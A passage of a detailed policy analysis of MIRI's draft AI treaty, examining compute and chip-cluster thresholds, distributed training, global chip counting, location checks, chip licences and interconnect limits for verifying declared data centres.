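where n is its size in H100-equivalents, s is the speed of one H100, u is the share of that speed that the training program actually uses, and t is the time in seconds. For 16 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation over a year of 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds,

C = 16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

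Scher and colleagues make the more favourable assumptions of 8-bit operations and 50 per cent utilisation, so their cluster performs 2.5 times as many operations in the same time.

| Limit in the draft | Time at 40% with 16-bit operations | Time at 50% with 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (ban on further training) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
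| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on any run) | 5 years | 2 years |

An owner could therefore exceed the monitoring limit within three weeks, on chips that nobody had to register. The cluster limit would have to be about 0.8 H100-equivalents, less than a single chip, to prevent this over a full year at 40 per cent utilisation. Scher and colleagues accept the gap because models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless. Compliance with the duty to report such runs would then depend mostly on honesty, at least among small owners.

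The ban on further training is a more serious problem. One unregistered cluster could do more than 10²³ FLOP of further training in ten weeks to six months. That is more computing than was used to train INTELLECT-1, and the owner could use it on a freely available model that someone else had already trained with far more. The cluster limit makes it slow to train a large model from scratch at one small site, but it protects much less against someone who starts with a good model.

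### The memory clause

Until 2026, the definition counted only computing speed. MIRI then changed it to cover any set of chips with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the fast memory the chips use directly. Sixteen H100s, at 80 GB each, have exactly this much.

Memory matters because each site in a DiLoCo run normally has to hold the entire model, along with a gradient for each parameter and the running averages that the training program uses to adjust it. In Rahman's simulations, this comes to between 14 and 16 bytes per parameter. At 14 bytes, the largest model that fits at one site has

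1,280 × 10⁹ / 14 ≈ 91 billion parameters

Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's A100 chips are slightly slower than 16 H100s, so they were exempt under the old definition, but they have 4,000 GB of memory. Rahman calculates that they could train a model with roughly 240 to 250 billion parameters.

The size of the model affects how good a model a developer can get from a given amount of computing. By the formula C = 6ND, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could train a model with 250 billion parameters on 6.7 trillion tokens, or 27 tokens per parameter, which is close to the 20 or so that give the best model for the computing used. The same run could train a 91-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, about 200 per parameter, but that model would be worse. A developer could still train a larger model by dividing it between sites, but compressing the intermediate results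 to send them over the internet would reduce the model's quality.

(Rahman adds that developers often choose to train a model for longer than this rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. A moderate excess is therefore not much of a handicap.)

Rahman estimates that the memory clause would force someone running a hidden network to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about 50 per cent. MIRI's blog post, published a month before the paper, gives the same fivefold increase in sites but says that the cost of training a frontier-scale model would nearly double. The 50 per cent figure is probably the better one to use because it is more recent and refers to a specific size of run.

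The costs rise much less than the number of sites because each site is smaller. Under the new definition, an owner could keep 16 A100s in one place without registering them, down from 50, so five times as many sites would need only 1.6 times as many chips. The extra sites probably help inspectors more than the extra cost does, since each site needs premises and people to look after it, and any of those people might report it.

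In Rahman's results, however, the clause raises the cost of hidden runs only between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cheapest hidden runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP already use sites with no more than 1,280 GB of memory, so the clause does not affect their cost. The range is useful for a treaty with a limit near the European one, but MIRI's own ban is at 10²⁴ FLOP, where the clause would not make violations more expensive.

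### Who else the memory clause covers

Rahman expects the clause to place little burden on legitimate users, because workstations and ordinary eight-chip servers have far less than 1,280 GB of memory. This is true of an H100 server, which has 640 GB, but not of every common model. Nesov puts the memory of Nvidia's eight-chip servers at about 600 to 1,400 GB, depending on the generation.

AMD's MI300X, a competitor to the H100, has 192 GB of memory and performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A server with eight of them has

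- a speed of 8 × 1,307 / 989 ≈ 10.6 H100-equivalents, well below the limit of 16
- a memory of 8 × 192 = 1,536 GB, a fifth above the limit of 1,280 GB.

So one standard AMD server becomes a covered chip cluster, and only because of the memory clause.

| Server with eight chips | Speed in H100-equivalents | Memory | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 8 | 640 GB | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 8 | 1,128 GB | No |
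| AMD MI300X | 10.6 | 1,536 GB | Yes, through memory only |
| Nvidia B200 | 18.2 | about 1,440 GB | Yes, through speed and memory |

Few individuals own any of these machines, so the clause still leaves hobbyists alone. It is more likely to affect universities, hospitals and small companies, which may well have bought the AMD server to run a large model on their own premises. DeepSeek-V3, for example, takes up about 671 GB at one byte per parameter, which is slightly too much for an H100 server but fits easily on an MI300X server. The agreement is not supposed to cover this kind of use.

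The server would also have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the authorities might have to move small clusters into larger data centres, where the owners would use them remotely. That may be impossible for a hospital that can't let patients' records leave the building. The country would have to update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved the chips. A category with fewer duties would make sense for single servers that exceed only the memory limit. Their owners could register them and accept occasional inspections but keep them where they are.

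It is also unclear which memory counts. MIRI says the new limit applies to high-bandwidth memory, a type that makers of specialised AI chips use. Rahman assumes that farms of graphics cards for film animation are exempt because they use another type. But the definition refers to "accelerator memory", which could include both. Fifty-four graphics cards with 24 GB each have 1,296 GB in total. If the drafters want to exempt animation studios, they should name the type of memory in the text.

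At one point, Rahman also says the clause applies only to clusters with 4,000 GB or more. This appears to be a slip, since the recommended limit everywhere else is 1,280 GB, but it makes the burden sound smaller than it would be.

### Adding up what one owner holds

Banking regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Customers can try to avoid a report by making several smaller deposits, so a bank must add together the deposits it knows one person made on the same day. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is also a crime, even if the money is legal. Rahman suggests that investigators could look for split chip purchases the way they look for split deposits.

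The MIRI draft forbids splitting up chips but has no clear rule for when to count separate chips together. It groups chips by where they are, how they are linked and what they do together, regardless of who owns them. An agreement could add a rule that all the chips one person or organisation owns, rents or controls count as a single set, wherever they are. Someone with 100 sites of 15 H100-equivalents each would then be counted as having 1,500 and would have to register every site.

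Under the present definition, inspectors would need evidence that two small sites were working together. Under a rule based on ownership, they would only need to show that the sites had the same owner and were together large enough to require registration. Inspectors can establish this from invoices, leases and company records, whereas they usually can't tell what two sites are doing from encrypted internet traffic.

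The rule would have to cover control as well as legal ownership, or people could evade it through shell companies and friends. Anti-money-laundering rules often treat someone who holds at least 25 per cent of a company as one of its real owners, and a treaty could borrow that test. Rented chips should count towards the customer's total as well as the cloud company's, because otherwise a developer could rent just under the limit from each of several providers.

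Some innocent owners would exceed the limit. A university where ten departments each have an eight-chip H100 server has 80 H100-equivalents, even if the departments don't know about each other's servers. The university could reasonably register them together and leave them where they are. Under the banking rules, the American tax authority seized money from small businesses that had made many small deposits of legal earnings, and in 2014 it said that it would largely stop doing this. To avoid penalizing innocent owners in the same way, a treaty should give them a chance to correct their registration before it treats them as violators.

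The comparison with banks has an important limit. A bank sees every deposit and has to report suspicious ones, while no intermediary watches what happens to a chip after delivery. But a chip remains in use for years, so an inspector can still count it long after the sale, whereas a cash deposit is over in minutes.

A rule based on ownership also doesn't deal with volunteer networks, whose machines have many owners. Some of these owners might need to register anyway, because eight B200 chips, the minimum for joining Covenant-72B, count as a covered cluster. Most contributors to Pluralis-8B would not, because they use consumer graphics cards. For networks like that, whoever organises the run should have to register it, since they will usually know its approximate size. If a run has no organiser, this rule applies to nobody.

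Governments are a harder case, because they may control both the chips and the records of who owns them.

### How much room to leave between the limits

The cluster limit and the ban on large runs need to be far enough apart that a few unregistered sites are not enough to break the ban. If each site can perform c FLOP in a year and the ban starts at F FLOP, a one-year run of that size takes F/c sites, or more if splitting the run reduces efficiency. With 8-bit operations at 50 per cent utilisation, a site with 16 H100-equivalents performs 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year.

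| Largest unregistered site | Sites for 10²⁴ FLOP | Sites for 10²⁵ FLOP | Sites for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 1 | about 3 | about 32 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 | 1 | about 3 |

The losses from splitting a run across sites add to this margin, especially for large runs. In Rahman's simulations, a run of about two years needs 2 sites for 10²⁴ FLOP, 34 for 10²⁵ and about 4,700 for 10²⁶, with hardware costing $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion respectively. Without the losses, the two larger runs would need roughly 12 and 120 sites. The estimates for 10²⁶ FLOP rely on a lot of extrapolation, but the differences are big enough that the general pattern is probably right.

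Two sites are hardly a margin. For a one-year run of 10²⁴ FLOP to need 1,000 sites before losses, MIRI would have to lower the cluster limit to about 0.03 H100-equivalents, which is less than many gaming graphics cards provide. No government could register all of those cards. A ban as low as 10²⁴ FLOP therefore has to depend mainly on other measures, such as tracking chips from the factory and rewarding people who report violations. The existing cluster limit would contribute much more to enforcing a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP.

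A gap between the reporting limit and the ban also allows for errors in measurement. Inspectors who estimate the size of a run from electricity use and chip counts could easily be wrong by a factor of three, as seismologists sometimes were about nuclear tests. A run estimated at 3 × 10²³ FLOP might already have reached about 10²⁴. The draft requires monitoring from 10²² FLOP, so inspectors would have plenty of time to improve their estimate of a declared run before it came near the ban.

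Setting the cluster limit well above or below the size of popular products would also help. Two standard H100 servers together are exactly at both the speed limit and the memory limit. An earlier version of the draft put the speed of 16 H100s at 15,840 trillion operations per second, and the current version puts it at 15,824, apparently because someone rounded the speed of one chip differently. A rounding choice shouldn't determine whether an ordinary pair of servers needs to be registered. A limit of 12 H100-equivalents would clearly include the pair and a limit of 20 would exclude it, if the drafters adjusted the memory limit to match.

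## Counting the chips

A complete count of the world's AI chips would avoid the hardest part of policing distributed training, which is proving that separate sites are working together. If every chip had a known owner and location, nobody could build a hidden network, however small its sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how rival states could check one another's AI projects, notes that tracking chips from manufacture to destruction could work even when a developer splits training among small clusters.

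The basic formula for the number of chips unaccounted for is U = P − D − X, where P is the number made, D the number declared and X the number scrapped. P, D and X come from different records, each with its own errors.

### What factories have made

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company statements, analysts' figures and news stories to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered. The estimated total as of December 2025 was about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025 and that the amount added was 2.7 times that of 2024. If either rate held in 2026, the stock is now around 45 million. That is an extrapolation, but the current stock is very likely well above 15.7 million.

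This kind of estimate can show where the industry is heading, but a treaty needs a better one. The estimate leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, because there are far fewer of them. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed and the MIRI draft uses 16-bit speed, so the same warehouse could have two different totals. The parties could avoid a dispute over totals by recording each chip's model and serial number and converting to a common measure of speed afterwards.

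Manufacturers know much more precisely what they have made. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers and server builders. This is feasible because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them, mostly with a process that probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

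These bottlenecks also let inspectors check one company's figures against another's. For example, an H100 needs five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the memory makers' sales should roughly match the number of chips that the other companies report. If they don't, some chips may be unreported.

### What owners report

Under the MIRI draft, each government would submit a register listing the location, type and number of all chips above the registration threshold, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Most of the register should be easy to compile because five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Most of the work would be in registering the other 29 per cent, which came to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

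Some owners will make mistakes and others will lie, so the authorities need to check owners' reports against records that someone else keeps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how to do this for American export controls. An auditor picks a random sample of chips and compares the export licence, invoice, carrier's tracking data, shipping documents and warehouse's record of what arrived. Each mismatch points to a particular stage of the journey.

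Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as weak by itself, because people can forge documents. The trail also gets harder to follow with each sale, as a few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world. American export records show how many chips a customer has received over the years, not how many it still has. Most owners have no legal duty to keep an inventory, so a registry would first have to require one. Customs statistics can help reveal unusual flows through third countries, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but they don't identify individual chips.

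Baker and colleagues would also verify the location and owner of randomly chosen chips. If a share f of all chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one per cent of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But if 80 chips were missing out of 15.7 million, inspectors would have to check about 580,000 for the same chance. Sampling can therefore catch large-scale cheating with few checks, but it is impractical for catching cheating on a small scale. Inspectors would also have to draw the sample from the factories' lists, since the owners' lists would omit undeclared chips.

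Inspectors would not need to visit every chip in the sample. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send a chip with a specified serial number to a nearby embassy or consulate. Data centres already remove and replace faulty chips, so this would disrupt them very little. A chip that arrives on time was almost certainly still in the country, though it may not have been at the address in the register.

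Checking serial numbers is not enough, because inspectors can be shown fakes. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and allege that the scheme included showing inspectors replica servers that didn't work. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that machines run. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and have it prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it.

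### Chips that have already gone missing

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That would be between 0.6 and 6 per cent of the world's stock at the end of that year. This tenfold range is very imprecise, but there does not seem to be a better estimate.

Court cases suggest that the number of diverted chips is not trivial. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 over chips worth billions of dollars. Each billion dollars would buy about 32,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Nvidia, however, called the diversion found so far insignificant compared with the computing power that China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*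 (2026).

Nvidia may be right about that comparison, but it's the wrong one for judging a limit on training. Even 100,000 missing H100s, running at 40 per cent of full speed, could perform more than 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. The cases authorities have found also give only a minimum for the number of missing chips.

The owner of a smuggled chip could still comply with the treaty by declaring it, even though its import may have broken American law. But owners have little reason to declare their chips if doing so leads to prosecution or confiscation. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments pay people who place their chips in monitored sites. An amnesty for past smuggling would probably bring in more chips. The United States would dislike rewarding people who broke its export controls, but it would have to weigh that against leaving the chips uncounted.

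### Moving chips to monitored sites

Under the MIRI draft, chips would be consolidated at fewer sites once the authorities had found them. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would normally have to move to a larger site. Inspectors should be able to reach each site from an international airport within about 12 hours.

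Scher and colleagues propose finding the biggest clusters first. Their schedule fits closely with the time each size of cluster would need to complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit operations at 50 per cent utilisation:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
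| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

This design is neat if each cluster works alone, but less convincing for distributed training. Ignoring any loss from splitting the run, ten clusters of 100 H100-equivalents could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, nearly three months before the authorities are due to have found them. A stricter timetable for small clusters may not be realistic, so the parties should expect this gap at the start.

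The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives each party 120 days to locate, list and consolidate every covered cluster. A government that followed the schedule exactly would be in breach for well over a year. It would be better to separate reporting from searching, for example by requiring owners to report within 120 days and giving governments two years to find those who didn't.

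After that, the register has to stay accurate. Under the draft, the coalition's technical body must approve every transfer, and inspectors may watch it. Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, and owners may not sell the parts. This is sensible, because otherwise the easiest way to explain a missing chip would be to claim it had been thrown away.

### Following new chips from the factory

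Tracking a chip from the day it is made is much easier than finding it years later. The MIRI draft would have monitors follow production from the processor and memory plants through testing, packaging and server assembly to installation at a declared site. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The agreement would normally allow chip sales between parties but not to countries outside it. The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter, because chips are typically useful for only a few years but a factory can keep making them for much longer. Even a sale of equipment between two parties would need approval from every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. The council could also cap annual production, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave.

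The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for monitoring factories. It let American and Soviet inspectors stand outside former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. AI chips are much smaller than missiles, and their function is hard to tell from the outside, so monitors would need to work inside the chip plants.

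Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth finding even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, not on their share of the total. If the stock tripled every year, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 would be less than 4 per cent of the total three years later. But each could still do as many operations as before, and better training methods may get more out of it. Although some will break down, counting only new chips would leave a large unmonitored reserve for several years.

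#### What Chinese production changes

When nearly all AI chips came from TSMC, the United States and its allies could estimate the world total without China's help. China now has its own growing chip industry. Epoch AI includes Huawei's chips in its count, but outsiders can't check those figures against TSMC's records. The international total would include chips made in China for Chinese customers only if the Chinese government reported them or let monitors into the plants.

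Monitoring would remain manageable if more factories were built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features below 14 nanometres, so monitoring a few more would mostly require hiring more people. Getting countries to consent would be harder. China would have to admit foreign monitors to an industry that it is building partly to escape American pressure, and would surely ask for equal access to plants that supply Nvidia. Taiwan makes most of the chips but could not easily sign as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that it already accepts international nuclear inspections through a separate arrangement, which could serve as a model.

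American policy could make chips easier or harder to count. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, supporters of the proposed Match Act think it could slow Chinese production by pressing allies to stop selling and maintaining chipmaking equipment in China. Slower production would keep the count simple for longer. But export controls give China a reason to develop equipment and factories that no foreign company can track.

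### Using reply times to locate a chip

A register says where a chip should be. To check this remotely, a trusted server can send the chip a random message, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The server measures the time taken, t. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can't be further away than

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. (The true distance is usually much less, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre and equipment along the way adds delays.) Replies to several servers narrow down the area. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is in the wrong place, since the network may simply be busy.

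This method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They rate the method as highly effective, but acknowledge that a determined owner could interfere with the timing or attack the servers. It also works only after a chip is installed and connected, so it would not detect a chip that disappeared on the way to the data centre.

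Location checks suit export controls better than an agreement on distributed training. An export official mainly wants to know whether a chip is in China or Malaysia, but a treaty inspector needs to know whether it is in the declared data centre or in a warehouse across town. Even a reply within one millisecond shows only that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server that queried it.

#### Which chips support it

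Researchers have built a basic version for the H100. Nvidia is developing its own, which Avellar and Grunewald expect to appear first on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. It already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which uses reply times and other data from the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also carry out physical checks after delivery, but that Nvidia has not said what happens to a company that refuses.

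Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20 million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that it is a program on the customer's server, not a tracker built into the chip. It is therefore useful for honest companies that want to prove where their chips are, but would be much less useful against a government that controls the server.

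#### What American law may require

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Infobae reports that companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could certainly do it, though they never put this in writing.

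The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act unanimously in March. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not when Eastland's report was written.

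Even then, the act would cover only chips that go abroad. An agreement between the United States and China would have to apply the same checks to American data centres, which is much harder to ask of Congress. The act would still be a useful trial, because it would show how often location checks fail and how many false alarms they produce before a treaty depends on them.

### Licences that run out

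Location checks can't do much about a chip that never replies. A chip could instead carry a digital licence that a regulator must renew periodically. If the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down, in one design to 1 per cent of its normal speed. This would help control distributed training because inspectors would not have to find a hidden chip to stop it from being useful.

AI chips do not yet come with licences that would meet the needs of a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the idea still needs research, although the H100 has some of the necessary parts. It has secret keys fused into it during manufacture, checks its basic software when it starts, and can prove its identity to another computer. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock later. Adapting this technology for AI chips could take 18 months to four years, and it might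 take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online.

Baker and colleagues are sceptical that chips can be made secure enough. Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel and AMD security technology in 2024. Manufacturers can repair some faults with a software update, but faults in the hardware usually stay for the life of the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government with its own laboratories may be able to break a licence that a smuggler can't.

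The political objection seems at least as serious. Whoever renews the licences can threaten to switch off another country's data centres, and few governments would accept that from a rival. One proposal would require several governments to agree before anyone could withhold a licence. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which each country renews its own licences on a small, known set of chips, while the other side monitors every request. The other side could count the chips that needed licences but could not refuse to license them. Giving up the power to enforce the agreement might be worthwhile for a better count.

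### How accurate the count has to be

At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year. If 1 per cent of the December 2025 stock were missing, the missing chips could do

157,000 × 1.25 × 10²² ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year

before any losses from splitting a run. This is about 2,000 times MIRI's proposed ban. To keep the missing capacity below 10²⁴ FLOP a year, the parties could lose track of only about 80 H100-equivalents in the whole world. That is four or five standard servers with eight B200 chips each. On the more favourable assumptions of Scher and colleagues about speed, the number falls to 32.

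| Limit on a one-year run | Missing H100-equivalents that could reach it | Per million, with a stock of 15.7 million | Per million, with a stock of 45 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 5 | 2 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 51 | 18 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 510 | 180 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 5,100 | 1,800 |

No registry is likely to be accurate to five parts in a million, especially if it has to include chips sold years before the registry began. Keeping the error to 510 in a million, or about one in 2,000, would still be hard, but seems possible for new chips that monitors have tracked from the factory. The required accuracy rises as the total number of chips grows, because the number needed for a forbidden run stays the same.

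Splitting a training run across sites makes it less efficient, so the parties can tolerate more missing chips. In Rahman's simulations of small unregistered sites, splitting multiplies the number of chips needed by about three for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and by about 40 for one of 10²⁶. The parties would be unwise to rely on this, because the owner of the missing chips might hide a few larger sites instead and lose much less efficiency.

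Scrapped chips alone could make the count unreliable. In the study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its Nvidia chips each year because of faults. At that rate, about 70,000 chips in a stock of 15.7 million would break each year, nearly 900 times the number that MIRI's limit would allow.

Errors in the different records also combine. If they are independent, the typical error in the number of undeclared chips is

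σ(U) = √(σ(P)² + σ(D)² + σ(X)²)

Suppose that the production figures are off by 0.1 per cent, or 15,700 chips, the scrap figures are off by a tenth, or 7,000 chips, and the declarations are exact. The typical error in the count is then about 17,000 chips. Errors alone could explain a gap of that size, but that many chips could perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Most of the error comes from the production figures, so the parties would gain little by improving the scrap records first.

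An accurate count can also become outdated before the next one. In the 90 days between updates of the register, 325 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The parties would need cameras or seals at the declared sites to be sure that chips stayed there between counts.

### The same problem with plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have done a similar calculation for decades. At a plant that handles plutonium, they start with the opening stock, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is still there. They call the result "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, even when no plutonium has been diverted, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error.

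The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. A large plant can separate about 8,000 kilograms a year, so an error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. An error of 1 per cent in the December 2025 chip count would be enough for about 20 one-year runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly 2,000 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is MIRI's limit. By this measure, the chip inspectors' problem would be about twice as bad as the one at a large plutonium plant under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 200 times as bad under MIRI's limit.

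Chips can be counted individually, like sealed fuel rods and unlike plutonium in a pipe, so inspectors should expect none to be missing and can ask for an explanation of each one that is. This works well for chips they have tracked since manufacture, but badly for chips that changed hands several times before anyone kept a register. The parties may have to accept an initial gap that they can't explain and concentrate on preventing it from growing.

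Counting chips could provide fairly strong evidence that nobody outside the monitored sites has enough new chips for a forbidden run, if factory records are good and the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP or more. It can't do this at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the parties would have to depend much more on informants and inspections. Counting also can't show what the declared chips are doing, whatever the limit.

The IAEA learned the limits of accounting in Iraq, where inspections focused on particular facilities failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Avellar and Grunewald note that the agency then began to use a much wider range of information about each country. A chip count could help direct that kind of search. An unexplained gap of 100,000 chips would justify looking for large hidden sites, while a gap of a few hundred might only reflect broken servers that were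 not reported.

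## Checking that declared sites are not part of a hidden run

A large registered data centre could contribute significantly to a hidden run using only a small part of its computing time. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 per cent of full speed, performs about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. One per cent of that would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which MIRI's draft bans training. Inspectors know where the site is and can count its chips, but its owner might claim that all the chips serve customers while some contribute to a training run elsewhere.

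Inspectors don't have to find the other sites to rule this out. If none of a site's chips are training a model, the site is not taking part in a distributed run, at least of the ordinary kind. There are several ways to check what chips are doing:

| Method | What inspectors measure | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnect limits | Amount of data moving between groups of chips | Very little | Software prototype on four chips |
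| Network taps with re-running | Content of the traffic | Model parameters and customers' data | Prototype taps, but re-running needs more research |
| Telemetry | The chips' own readings of power, temperature and use | Very little | Tested on nine chip models, but owners can falsify the readings |
| Power sensors | Electricity entering a chip or building | Details of the model, if the sensor is fast | Tests on single chips and simulations |
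| Security features in chips | Code and memory on the chip | Potentially everything the chip does | Basic versions on sale, but not secure enough for a treaty |

### Limiting the data that groups of chips exchange

Chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they run one for customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) made an early case for using this difference. A data centre would keep the fast links inside groups of, say, 128 chips and slow down the links between groups. Each group could still run a model for customers, because questions and answers are short, but the groups could not efficiently share the gradients needed to train a large model.

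Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the size of the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each copy of the model would send and receive a two-byte gradient for every parameter about once every ten seconds. In inference, a group of 72 chips might process 10,000 tokens per chip per second, at two bytes per token:

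- Training: 2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes / 10 seconds ≈ 270 GB per second
- Inference: 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB per second

In July 2026, they published a test of the idea on two nodes with two A100 chips each. Scher supervised the project, so it is not an independent check on MIRI's proposals. For ordinary training, they fine-tuned two small models across both nodes, one of them with 8 billion parameters. For inference, they ran models that answered text questions and generated images and short videos. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, synchronising the nodes every 500 steps.

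| Work | Traffic between the nodes, in MB per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,000–3,000 |
| DiLoCo training | Bursts of 150–200 |
| Proposed limit | 1 |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 0.7 |
| Text answers | About 0.01 |

The DiLoCo training method cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts still triggered an alert set at 1 MB per second. Normal inference stayed below that threshold, though image generation came fairly close. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded it, so an agreement would need to exempt model loading.

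A hard cap on bandwidth would do more than an alert because it would slow the run. At 1 MB per second, sending the 100 GB from the DiLoCo run would take about 28 hours. The ordinary run, at 2 GB per second, sent 100 times as much in about an hour and a half.

These results are encouraging, but tests on four chips with small models can't show much about a real data centre. Each model fitted on one or two chips, so the nodes barely needed to communicate during inference. Companies often spread a large model over dozens of chips, which exchange a lot of data for each answer. The limit would therefore have to apply around the whole group and be higher. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy group of 72 chips would send more than 1 MB per second in honest use.

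The monitoring software also ran on the machines it was monitoring. In a real inspection, those machines would belong to the party under suspicion, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that that party could easily falsify the figures. A treaty would need separate equipment that both sides trust. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, which builds hardware for this kind of research, has built a working prototype of a limiter that runs on separate network processors.

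More advanced training methods would exceed the proposed limit by a smaller margin. Participants in Covenant-72B uploaded at no more than about 14 MB per second, or 14 times the limit, while the DiLoCo run in the test exceeded it at least 150-fold. If training methods keep improving, the limit will have to fall, but it can't fall below what honest customers need.

#### A stricter design

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the company Lucid Computing, proposes a design that also restricts memory and the routes data can take. The design would divide a data centre into "pods" just large enough to run today's biggest models. A router would send each customer's request to a random pod, which would make it hard for one pod to pass work to another.

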